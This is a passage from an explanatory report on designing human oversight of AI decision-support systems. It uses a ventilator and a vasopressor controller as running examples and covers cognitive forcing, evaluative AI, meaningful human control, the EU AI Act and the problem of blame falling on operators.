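### Why explanations often fail

Designers often respond to this problem by having the system explain its advice. The ventilator might add "because pressure has reached 40 and is rising". This is true in both faults, so the explanation makes the advice more persuasive without helping the nurse check it.

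*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. The stacked bar meets this condition because the nurse can see at a glance whether her patient's lungs are under strain. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that people rarely analyse each explanation and instead form a general impression of the machine's competence, which the mere presence of explanations can improve.

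Even experts may not use explanations to detect errors. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient. The physicians chose doses of fluid and a vasopressor, then saw an AI system's recommendation with four kinds of explanation. In two of each physician's six cases, the recommended dose was dangerously high or low. The physicians were under no time pressure.

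The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, which includes physicians who only asked for a senior opinion. Eye-tracking data from half of the physicians showed that they looked more often at the AI's screen when the advice was unsafe, but no more often at the explanations, the patient's chart or the monitor. They probably caught the errors because they had already chosen a dose and the AI's dose was far from theirs. Less extreme errors would be harder to catch this way.

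These physicians were 2.9 times as likely to stop unsafe advice as safe advice. When there are only two possible actions, vetoes with this ratio improve accuracy only if the machine is right less than 74% of the time. However, preventing an extreme dose may justify many needless stops.

### Making people think before they see the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person think about the problem. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

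Buçinca and colleagues tested it on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. The researchers tried three forcing designs:

- **Commit:** participants answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
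- **Ask:** the suggestion appeared only if participants clicked a button.

They compared these with designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and with no AI at all.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
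| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but they would still have done much better without the AI on the meals where it was wrong. Their accuracy over all meals hardly changed, which implies that forcing made them slightly worse when the AI was right. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer waiting to committing.

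Participants liked the forcing designs only slightly less. They rated them as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). They were also a little less keen to use them often (3.62 compared with 3.78) and trusted them less (3.72 compared with 3.91), but neither of these differences was significant. Higher ratings for trust and preference went with worse performance when the advice was wrong, which is a concern for anyone who chooses software by asking its users.

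Forcing has worked less well in some other settings. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* notes that forcing has increased automation bias in some studies.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested the commit design with professionals. The researchers randomly assigned 70 US physicians diagnosing written cases to see a language model's opinion either at the start or after giving their own answer. Physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85% and took 631 seconds per case, while those who answered first scored 82% and took 688 seconds. Neither difference was significant, though the AI-first group did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Both groups beat the 75% that physicians scored with conventional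 resources. The researchers planted no errors, and the model alone scored about as well as the physicians did with it, so independent thought had few opportunities to help.

The trial also revealed a flaw in the commit design. Physicians pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the model's supposedly independent opinion seemed to draw on those answers despite instructions not to. Software should therefore generate its assessment before it receives the operator's.

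In the ventilator case, a 30-second wait would use two-thirds of the nurse's available time. Recording her own judgment could take five seconds if she only had to tap "tube", "lungs" or "not sure" before seeing the advice. AI Consult likewise comments only after a clinician has recorded a decision. But if nurses had to tap for every minor alarm, they would soon do it without thinking, as developers do with repeated approval requests.

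### Offering evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Tim Miller (2023, not the Miller who developed Playbook) thinks cognitive forcing does not go far enough. He imagines two friends who help with difficult decisions. Bluster always tells you the right answer and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and tells you what counts for and against it. Miller thinks cognitive forcing only delays Bluster's answer.

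Miller calls the alternative "evaluative AI". The software may narrow the options but does not necessarily recommend one. The user chooses which option to examine, and the software gives evidence for and against it. In his example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. For one of the three, a type of skin cancer, it lists the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for the diagnosis, and its asymmetric shape and itchiness as evidence against.

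He argues that this suits the way experts think. He cites a study by Rudolph in which trainee anaesthetists who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it.

For the ventilator, a designer could remove "reduce pressure" and show this instead:

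| Possible cause | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked tube | Pressure inside the lungs is unchanged; the nurse removed thick mucus an hour ago | No mucus visible in the tube |
| Stiff lungs | Yesterday's X-ray showed fluid | Pressure inside the lungs is unchanged |

A nurse who had guessed "lungs" because she remembered the X-ray would now see the strongest reason to doubt it.

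#### Mixed results in experiments

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that showing people evidence for and against hypotheses made them more accurate and less reliant on the software than giving them recommendations did, although they also rejected correct advice slightly more often. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement in decisions, and participants engaged only superficially with the evidence. Miller had acknowledged that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

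*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* reports an experiment in which 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Accuracy was similar with and without recommendations, but people who received recommendations accepted a theme on weaker evidence than people without AI, and explanations increased this effect. People who could only explore the evidence did not differ significantly from those without AI. The paper presents the lower threshold as a hidden bias, but people without AI were very reluctant to accept a theme, so lowering their threshold was not necessarily harmful. Exploring the evidence also took longer, at an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 with a plain recommendation.

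In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 emergency clinicians a limited time to decide whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Some cases came with no AI support, some with an organised summary of the patient's information, and some with the summary and a recommendation, which was wrong a quarter of the time. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no support. The summary alone was not significantly better than no support, but it was also not significantly worse than the summary with a recommendation.

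The recommendations probably did not cause all of the improvement. In about a third of the decisions that were supposed to include a recommendation, clinicians answered and moved on before it appeared. In cases where a recommendation was planned, final answers that clinicians chose before it appeared were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% in cases with only a summary. Part of this gap arises because the 64% figure excludes clinicians who later corrected a wrong answer, but that probably does not explain all of it.

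Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent, important decisions that leave time to explore. A ventilator alarm does not leave that time. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes building such tools on computational argumentation, a formal way to represent how claims support or attack each other, but it sets out a research agenda and does not test the approach.

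### Redirecting the machine without stopping it

If the nurse's only controls are "accept" and "reject", she can work out that the tube is blocked and still have no way to use that knowledge in the software. Directability requires a range of interventions:

1. Reject one suggestion and let the software continue.
2. Forbid any changes for two minutes while she works.
3. Set a limit, such as no breath smaller than 400 ml.
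4. Tell the software that the tube is blocked and have it recalculate.
5. Take over all the settings.
6. Disconnect the ventilator and squeeze air into the patient's lungs with a hand-held bag.

The later steps generally give the operator more influence but also more work. If a designer provides only the last two, the operator has to choose between tolerating a mistake and doing the whole task herself.

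Designers can also make actions reversible. The ventilator could give five smaller breaths, which take 20 seconds at a normal rate, and then return to the old settings unless the nurse keeps the new ones. That way, the new settings don't stay in place if another patient distracts her. But restoring the old settings does not undo the effects on the patient. A patient can probably tolerate slightly smaller breaths for 20 seconds but may not tolerate them for an hour, so the screen should show how long the change has lasted.

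A stop control is useful when the stopped state is safe, as it is for many infusions. Stopping a ventilator leaves the patient without air, so a stop button would be dangerous to press and therefore useless against a bad recommendation. Security analysts can face a similar problem, because disconnecting a hospital server may shut out an intruder but also cut wards off from their records.

The designer has to separate stopping the software from stopping the process it controls. On a ventilator, a button marked "stop automatic changes" would keep the breaths coming, but the designer still has to choose the settings. Keeping the current ones preserves any error the software has just made. Returning to the last settings the nurse approved avoids that error, but the patient's condition may have changed since then. Neither option is always safe, so the button should show which settings it will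 use. If the ventilator itself fails, the nurse needs a manual resuscitation bag within reach and recent practice in using it.

### What fits into 45 seconds

| Addition to the screen | What the nurse gains | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Next action and countdown | She knows what happens if she does nothing | 3 |
| Stacked pressure bar | She can see whether the tube or the lungs have changed | 5 |
| One-tap guess before advice | She has her own judgement to compare with the advice | 5 |
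| Forced wait | She has time to think | 30 |
| Evidence for and against each cause | She has reasons to doubt her guess | 20 |
| Five-breath trial | She sees how the patient responds | 20 |

The forced wait is the one Buçinca and colleagues used. The 20 seconds for evidence is the extra time people spent on word puzzles, so it is at best a rough guide for alarms. The trial's length follows from the breathing rate, and the other times are guesses.

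Together, these additions would take 83 seconds, or 53 without the forced wait, which is still too long. The countdown, the bar and the guess take 13 seconds, which leaves time for either the evidence or the trial, but not both. If the bar points to a blocked tube, the nurse should skip the trial, because smaller breaths can't help. If it points to stiff lungs, the trial is probably the better use of her time, because it starts the treatment while she watches. A hospital would have to check these times on a simulator with its own nurses, including some at the end of a night shift.

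## Turning meaningful human control into requirements

Meaningful human control requires people to have enough knowledge, time, ability and authority to govern what a system does and answer for it. A ventilator screen that a nurse can understand in 45 seconds won't help her if she has six patients to watch, or if she needs a doctor's permission to change a setting. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and critics complained that it gave designers no practical guidance. Researchers have since tried to turn it into requirements that designers can build to and inspectors can check.

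### Tracking and tracing

Much of this work builds on two conditions that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018, and which Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, restate for engineers:

- **Tracking:** the system, including the people who work with it, responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances.
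- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system properly understands what it can do, what effects it may have, and their own responsibility for them.

A designer can test whether a system tracks a relevant reason by changing that reason and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes too. A mercury thermometer tracks temperature because its column moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does. Similarly, someone who always takes the better-paid job tracks money, even if she gives other reasons for her choice.

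Both conditions can fail even when a person must approve every action. Suppose a controller proposes doses of a vasopressor, aiming for the same blood pressure in every patient, and a nurse must press "confirm" before any dose changes. One patient has just had an artery repaired, and the surgeon wants her blood pressure kept low because the repair could bleed. The controller has no setting for this. It proposes a higher dose, and the nurse, who normally works on another ward and has never used the controller, confirms it.

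The button works, and if the nurse had pressed "reject", the dose would have stayed the same. But tracking fails because the surgeon's reason made no difference: the nurse and the controller would have done the same for a patient without a repaired artery. Tracing fails too if nobody else understood the danger. Perhaps the supplier's engineers assumed that hospitals would exclude such patients, while the managers who bought the controller assumed that the engineers had allowed for them.

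A system can also meet the tracking condition without meeting the tracing condition. Tiebosch (2024), in *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, imagines a man with no medical training who orders a diagnosis from an advanced system. The system does what he wants, so it tracks his intentions, but he can't judge the result, so tracing fails. Strictly, it fails only if the designers also lack the necessary understanding, because the condition requires just one suitable person. This is a weak demand, since an engineer in another country might satisfy it even if nobody at the bedside understood the system.

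Tracking raises a different problem when people's reasons conflict. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order reasons by their distance from the action. Wanting to lock a door is closer to the action than wanting to keep burglars out. Under one rule they consider, the system follows a closer reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distant one. The system could then ignore its operator's command and still be under meaningful human control. For example, a hospital's policy might override a nurse's attempt to stop a dose. Meaningful human control therefore doesn't guarantee the operator any agency, because the control may belong to managers, designers or lawmakers.

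In Wen's steering game, the computer's help made people feel more in control. Such experiments are evidence only about that feeling, although Tiebosch thinks they support the tracking condition.

### Four properties of a system under control

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived four more practical properties from the two conditions by brainstorming across engineering, philosophy and design.

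The first is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated driving system can work. A moral domain also specifies the situations in which the system ought to work. For the vasopressor controller, the domain might exclude patients with an upper limit on their blood pressure, and the software could be designed not to start until a doctor has recorded whether the patient has such a limit. Software can enforce some boundaries automatically, such as keeping a drone out of a forbidden area. Moral boundaries are less clear, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want people to decide borderline cases.

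The second property is that people and machines have compatible models of the task and of each other's limits. If a driver thinks the car is steering while the software treats the driver as in charge, nobody is steering. Similarly, the nurse may have thought the controller took account of the operation.

The third concerns the balance between three things:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over what they can control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. The nurse had the authority to accept or reject a dose but not the ability to judge it. The hospital should have trained her, or given the decision to someone else.

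The fourth property is a two-way link between what people decide and what the machine does. Anyone who makes a decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for what the machine does as a result. After an accident, investigators should be able to find the decisions that led to it. The hospital's log would have to record who chose the standard blood pressure and who approved the controller for surgical patients, as well as who pressed "confirm".

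Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider each property necessary but don't claim that the four together are sufficient. The properties come in degrees, and how much of each is enough is an open question. Meaningful human control also doesn't make a system ethical, because people can knowingly use a system they fully control to do harm.

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviews work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare and arrives at nine operational principles. Two are tracking and tracing themselves. Five more ask designers to:

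- distinguish the people who operate a system from those who influence it from further away;
- treat the technology, its users and its regulators as one system;
- apply the concept when evaluating a system as well as when designing it;
- involve a wide range of stakeholders;
- specify how the operator and the machine share the work.

The other two, redundancy and updating, are more useful additions. Redundancy means having a backup when control fails, such as a remote supervisor, and Calvert notes that the original theory lacks it. Updating covers the operator's learning on the job and deliberate changes from outside, such as new software or further training. These can work against each other, since a software update that improves the controller may make the nurse's knowledge of it out of date. Her training should therefore depend on the software version as well as how long ago she took the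 course.

### A method for military teams

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter standard. People must make every moral decision, meaning any decision that affects human values such as safety or privacy. Machines may only carry out moral decisions that people have already made. A guided torpedo clearly meets this standard. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain type of ship is a less clear case, and an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat is even more doubtful. Van Diggelen and colleagues acknowledge that drawing the line takes expert judgement.

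Their method begins with an analysis of the mission, to find out who will make which moral decisions, with what information and under how much time pressure. Designers then choose a pattern for dividing the work, test it in a laboratory and revise it. One of their examples is a surveillance drone that inspects an area more thoroughly when it flies low, but also intrudes more on civilians' privacy:

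| Pattern | What happens | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time control | The operator watches and takes over if civilians appear | She has little time to think |
| Prior control | A person forbids low flight over civilians before the mission | The person may not foresee the situation |
| Both | A person sets the rule in advance, and the operator can change it during the flight | The operator may change the rule in haste |
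| Machine alert | Software recognises that civilians are present and leaves the decision to the operator | If the software misses them, nobody decides |

A Patriot crew with 15 seconds to judge a target has to rely mostly on prior control. Van Diggelen and colleagues generally recommend making moral decisions as early as possible and keeping real-time control for last-minute adjustments.

They tried the method on a scenario in which teams of three soldiers and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots search a town after an explosion. Eight soldiers walked through it on a treadmill in virtual reality. Several wanted to stay in control, but not if it meant approving many of the robots' activities. Participants also said they felt less in control when they didn't know what an out-of-sight robot was doing. The designers therefore added requirements to limit communication and to help soldiers keep track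 of each robot's location and activity. This kind of test can find problems early with few resources, but what eight people felt in a simulation can't show which pattern leads to better decisions.

### Value sensitive design as a procedure

Value sensitive design is a method for taking human values into account throughout the design of a technology. Umbrello (2021), in *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control*, divides it into analysing the context, identifying values, formulating requirements and building prototypes. For the vasopressor controller, the procedure might go like this:

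1. **Identify the stakeholders.** They include the nurse, the surgeon and the supplier, but also the patient, who never touches the controller.
2. **Specify their values.** For this patient, "safety" means avoiding both organ damage from low pressure and bleeding from high pressure. The nurse may also value having time for other patients.
3. **Derive requirements.** Safety implies that the patient's pressure should stay within limits set for her. That in turn implies that the software must not start until a doctor has entered those limits.
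4. **Test a prototype.** Nurses use it on simulated patients who differ only in their limits. If the doses don't differ as they should, the design fails, and it also fails the tracking condition.

Writing down the third step as a hierarchy lets anyone trace a feature back to the value it serves. For example, an engineer who wants to remove the compulsory question about limits can see why it is there.

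Machine learning complicates the procedure because a system that keeps learning may stop reflecting the values its designers built in. Umbrello and the philosopher Ibo van de Poel therefore extend the procedure to cover the system's whole life, so that designers monitor the system in use and redesign it if necessary.

A week after the virtual-reality trial, the soldiers attended a workshop to discuss conflicts between values, such as speed against care, and their own safety against that of civilians. One said that if they had wanted to avoid all risk to their own troops, they might as well have stayed at home. Van Diggelen and colleagues say that such analyses typically include representatives of civilians, but all the participants here were soldiers, so nobody whose home the robots might search helped to weigh privacy against security. The procedure can also reveal a conflict between values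 without settling it, in which case somebody with authority still has to decide whether speed or care comes first.

### What an overseer needs

Even if all of this goes well, the person on duty may be unsuitable. Sarah Sterz and colleagues propose in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions. The examples in the last column apply these conditions to the nurse.

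| Condition | What it means | How the nurse could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | The "reject" button doesn't work |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation and what she can do about it | Nobody told her about the repaired artery |
| Self-control | She can decide on an action and carry it out | She is too tired to keep her attention on a steady display |
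| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, while giving other concerns due weight | Each rejection requires a written report, so she confirms doses she doubts |

Sterz and colleagues call a broken stop button a "pseudo-option", because the overseer only seems to have a choice. They argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The fourth condition, fitting intentions, matters when one person has two duties. For example, a manager who must both hire the best candidates and prevent unfair rejections may neglect the second duty when it interferes with the first.

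The list is useful because the failures have different remedies. For example, a clearer display won't help an exhausted nurse, and training won't fix a broken button. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links the conditions to job design and suggests that satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely.

The definitions require only "sufficient" knowledge and power, however, so a hospital can't use them to work out how much is enough. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness, arguing that different settings need different amounts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* instead judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A hospital needs both approaches, because a count of injuries shows whether oversight is working, and the four conditions help explain why when it isn't.

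### Oversight in layers

That framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. It separates a task from its oversight and divides oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, people correct individual outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, people look for patterns across many cases and retrain or redesign the system. In compliance oversight, officers enforce laws and contracts.

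One of its examples is software that detects bleeding on head scans. Suppose an update makes the software miss 10% of bleeds instead of 5%. A radiologist who sees ten bleeds a month would see the software's misses rise from one every two months to one a month, which could easily be chance. A safety officer with data on 1,000 bleeds a month from many hospitals would see them rise from 50 to 100. The officer can have the software corrected for future patients, but only the radiologist can help the patient whose scan is being read.

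Langer and colleagues report that the seminar's participants also discussed a person who remotely oversees a fleet of self-driving cars. The cars would make urgent decisions themselves and refer other critical situations to her. Participants asked whether a car always has a safe state it can enter, and whether the overseer could always put it into one. They also wanted her to learn, before she took over, where the car was, why it needed her and what she could do about it.

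### Requirements that a hospital can check

The hospital could combine these ideas in a short list for its vasopressor controller. The figures are invented.

| Subject | Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | No nurse supervises more than two controllers | Count at random times, including nights |
| Training | Each nurse can recognise faulty doses and unsuitable patients before she works alone, and again after each major update | Mix planted errors with correct doses |
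| Time | Nurses stop at least 95% of dangerous faults before they do harm | Run faults in a simulator at normal staffing levels |
| Authority to halt | The nurse can stop automatic changes without permission and then set the dose herself | Hold unannounced drills, and review what happened to staff who used the control |

The staffing limit follows from the time limit. Suppose each controller needs the nurse twice an hour for two minutes, she always finishes one job before starting the next, and a fault does harm unless she turns to it within a minute. With two controllers, a fault in one waits too long if it occurs during the first minute of a job on the other. That is two minutes in every hour, so she would reach about 3% of faults too late. With three controllers, she would reach almost 7% too late and could not meet the 95% standard even if she never made a mistake.

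Checking the time limit takes more than a brief demonstration. To be 95% confident that nurses stop more than 95% of faults, the hospital would have to see them stop 59 out of 59.

The authority to halt a system has to exist in practice as well as in written policy. If a manager reprimands a nurse for stopping a controller as a precaution that proves unnecessary, the nurse still has the causal power to stop it next time but will be less willing to use that power.

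### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into law. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them during use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In Langer and colleagues' report, the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explains that oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context. She adds that the overseer must be able to intervene, for instance by stopping the system or overriding its output.

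The developer decides which measures to build in and which to leave to the organisation that uses the system. Under Article 26, that organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. People who use a system privately have no duty to oversee it.

The duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

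Lauber-Rönsberg notes that the Act contains few technical specifications. It requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, but a hospital would still have to work out how many controllers one nurse can supervise. The seminar's legal experts hoped that technical standards would clarify such duties. The experts also left open whether the Act permits highly autonomous systems in high-risk settings.

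### Green's objection

Laws like this may make flawed systems look acceptable without making them safer. Ben Green raised this objection in 2022 after analysing 41 policy documents from around the world. His criticism, as *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* summarises it, is that rules requiring human oversight assume people can catch a system's mistakes, but evidence that they do so reliably is lacking. Green wants evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do so.

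Sterz and colleagues reply that people sometimes do catch errors, and that designers can give them tasks at which they succeed. One method is conformal prediction, in which software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The software acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. Restricting people's choices this way has made the joint decisions more accurate on some tasks. But the chosen probability is guaranteed only for cases like those used to set up the method, so it might not hold for an unusual patient.

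This shows that oversight can work, but Green argues that organisations rely on it without checking. It would be better to accept his demand and let a hospital use the controller only if its own nurses pass the tests. That condition would make it much harder to use the rule to justify a flawed system.

It would still leave hard questions about who sets the pass mark and who chooses the planted faults, since a supplier could pick easy ones. Some systems may also be too fast for anyone to oversee yet do less harm than the staff they replace. A test strict enough to exclude the systems Green is worried about would keep these out of hospitals too.

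### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which a person absorbs the blame for a system's failure. The term reverses the role of a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a car that suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver is formally in charge when the car crashes, but never had the time or awareness to prevent it. The nurse who confirmed the dose is in the same position.

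Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' third property answers this objection in principle, since nobody should bear more responsibility than their authority and ability allow. Under Sterz and colleagues' definition, the nurse was not morally responsible for the bleeding, because she didn't know enough to prevent it. The definition also allows several people to be responsible for the same risk, so even if she had known enough, her responsibility would not have excused the managers who approved the controller for surgical patients.

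But employers, courts and the public don't have to follow this reasoning. Sterz and colleagues warn that their concept of responsibility is not a legal one, and in the crash study mentioned earlier, members of the public blamed drivers for unavoidable accidents. Better requirements might even make a nurse easier to blame, because her training certificate and a working stop control would suggest that she could have acted, even if the hospital had given her a third controller that night. The records could also mislead investigators. The hospital's software logs her click to the second, while the decision to use one target pressure for every patient may be recorded only in an old email at the supplier. Unless the log includes both, investigators will find her click before they find that decision.
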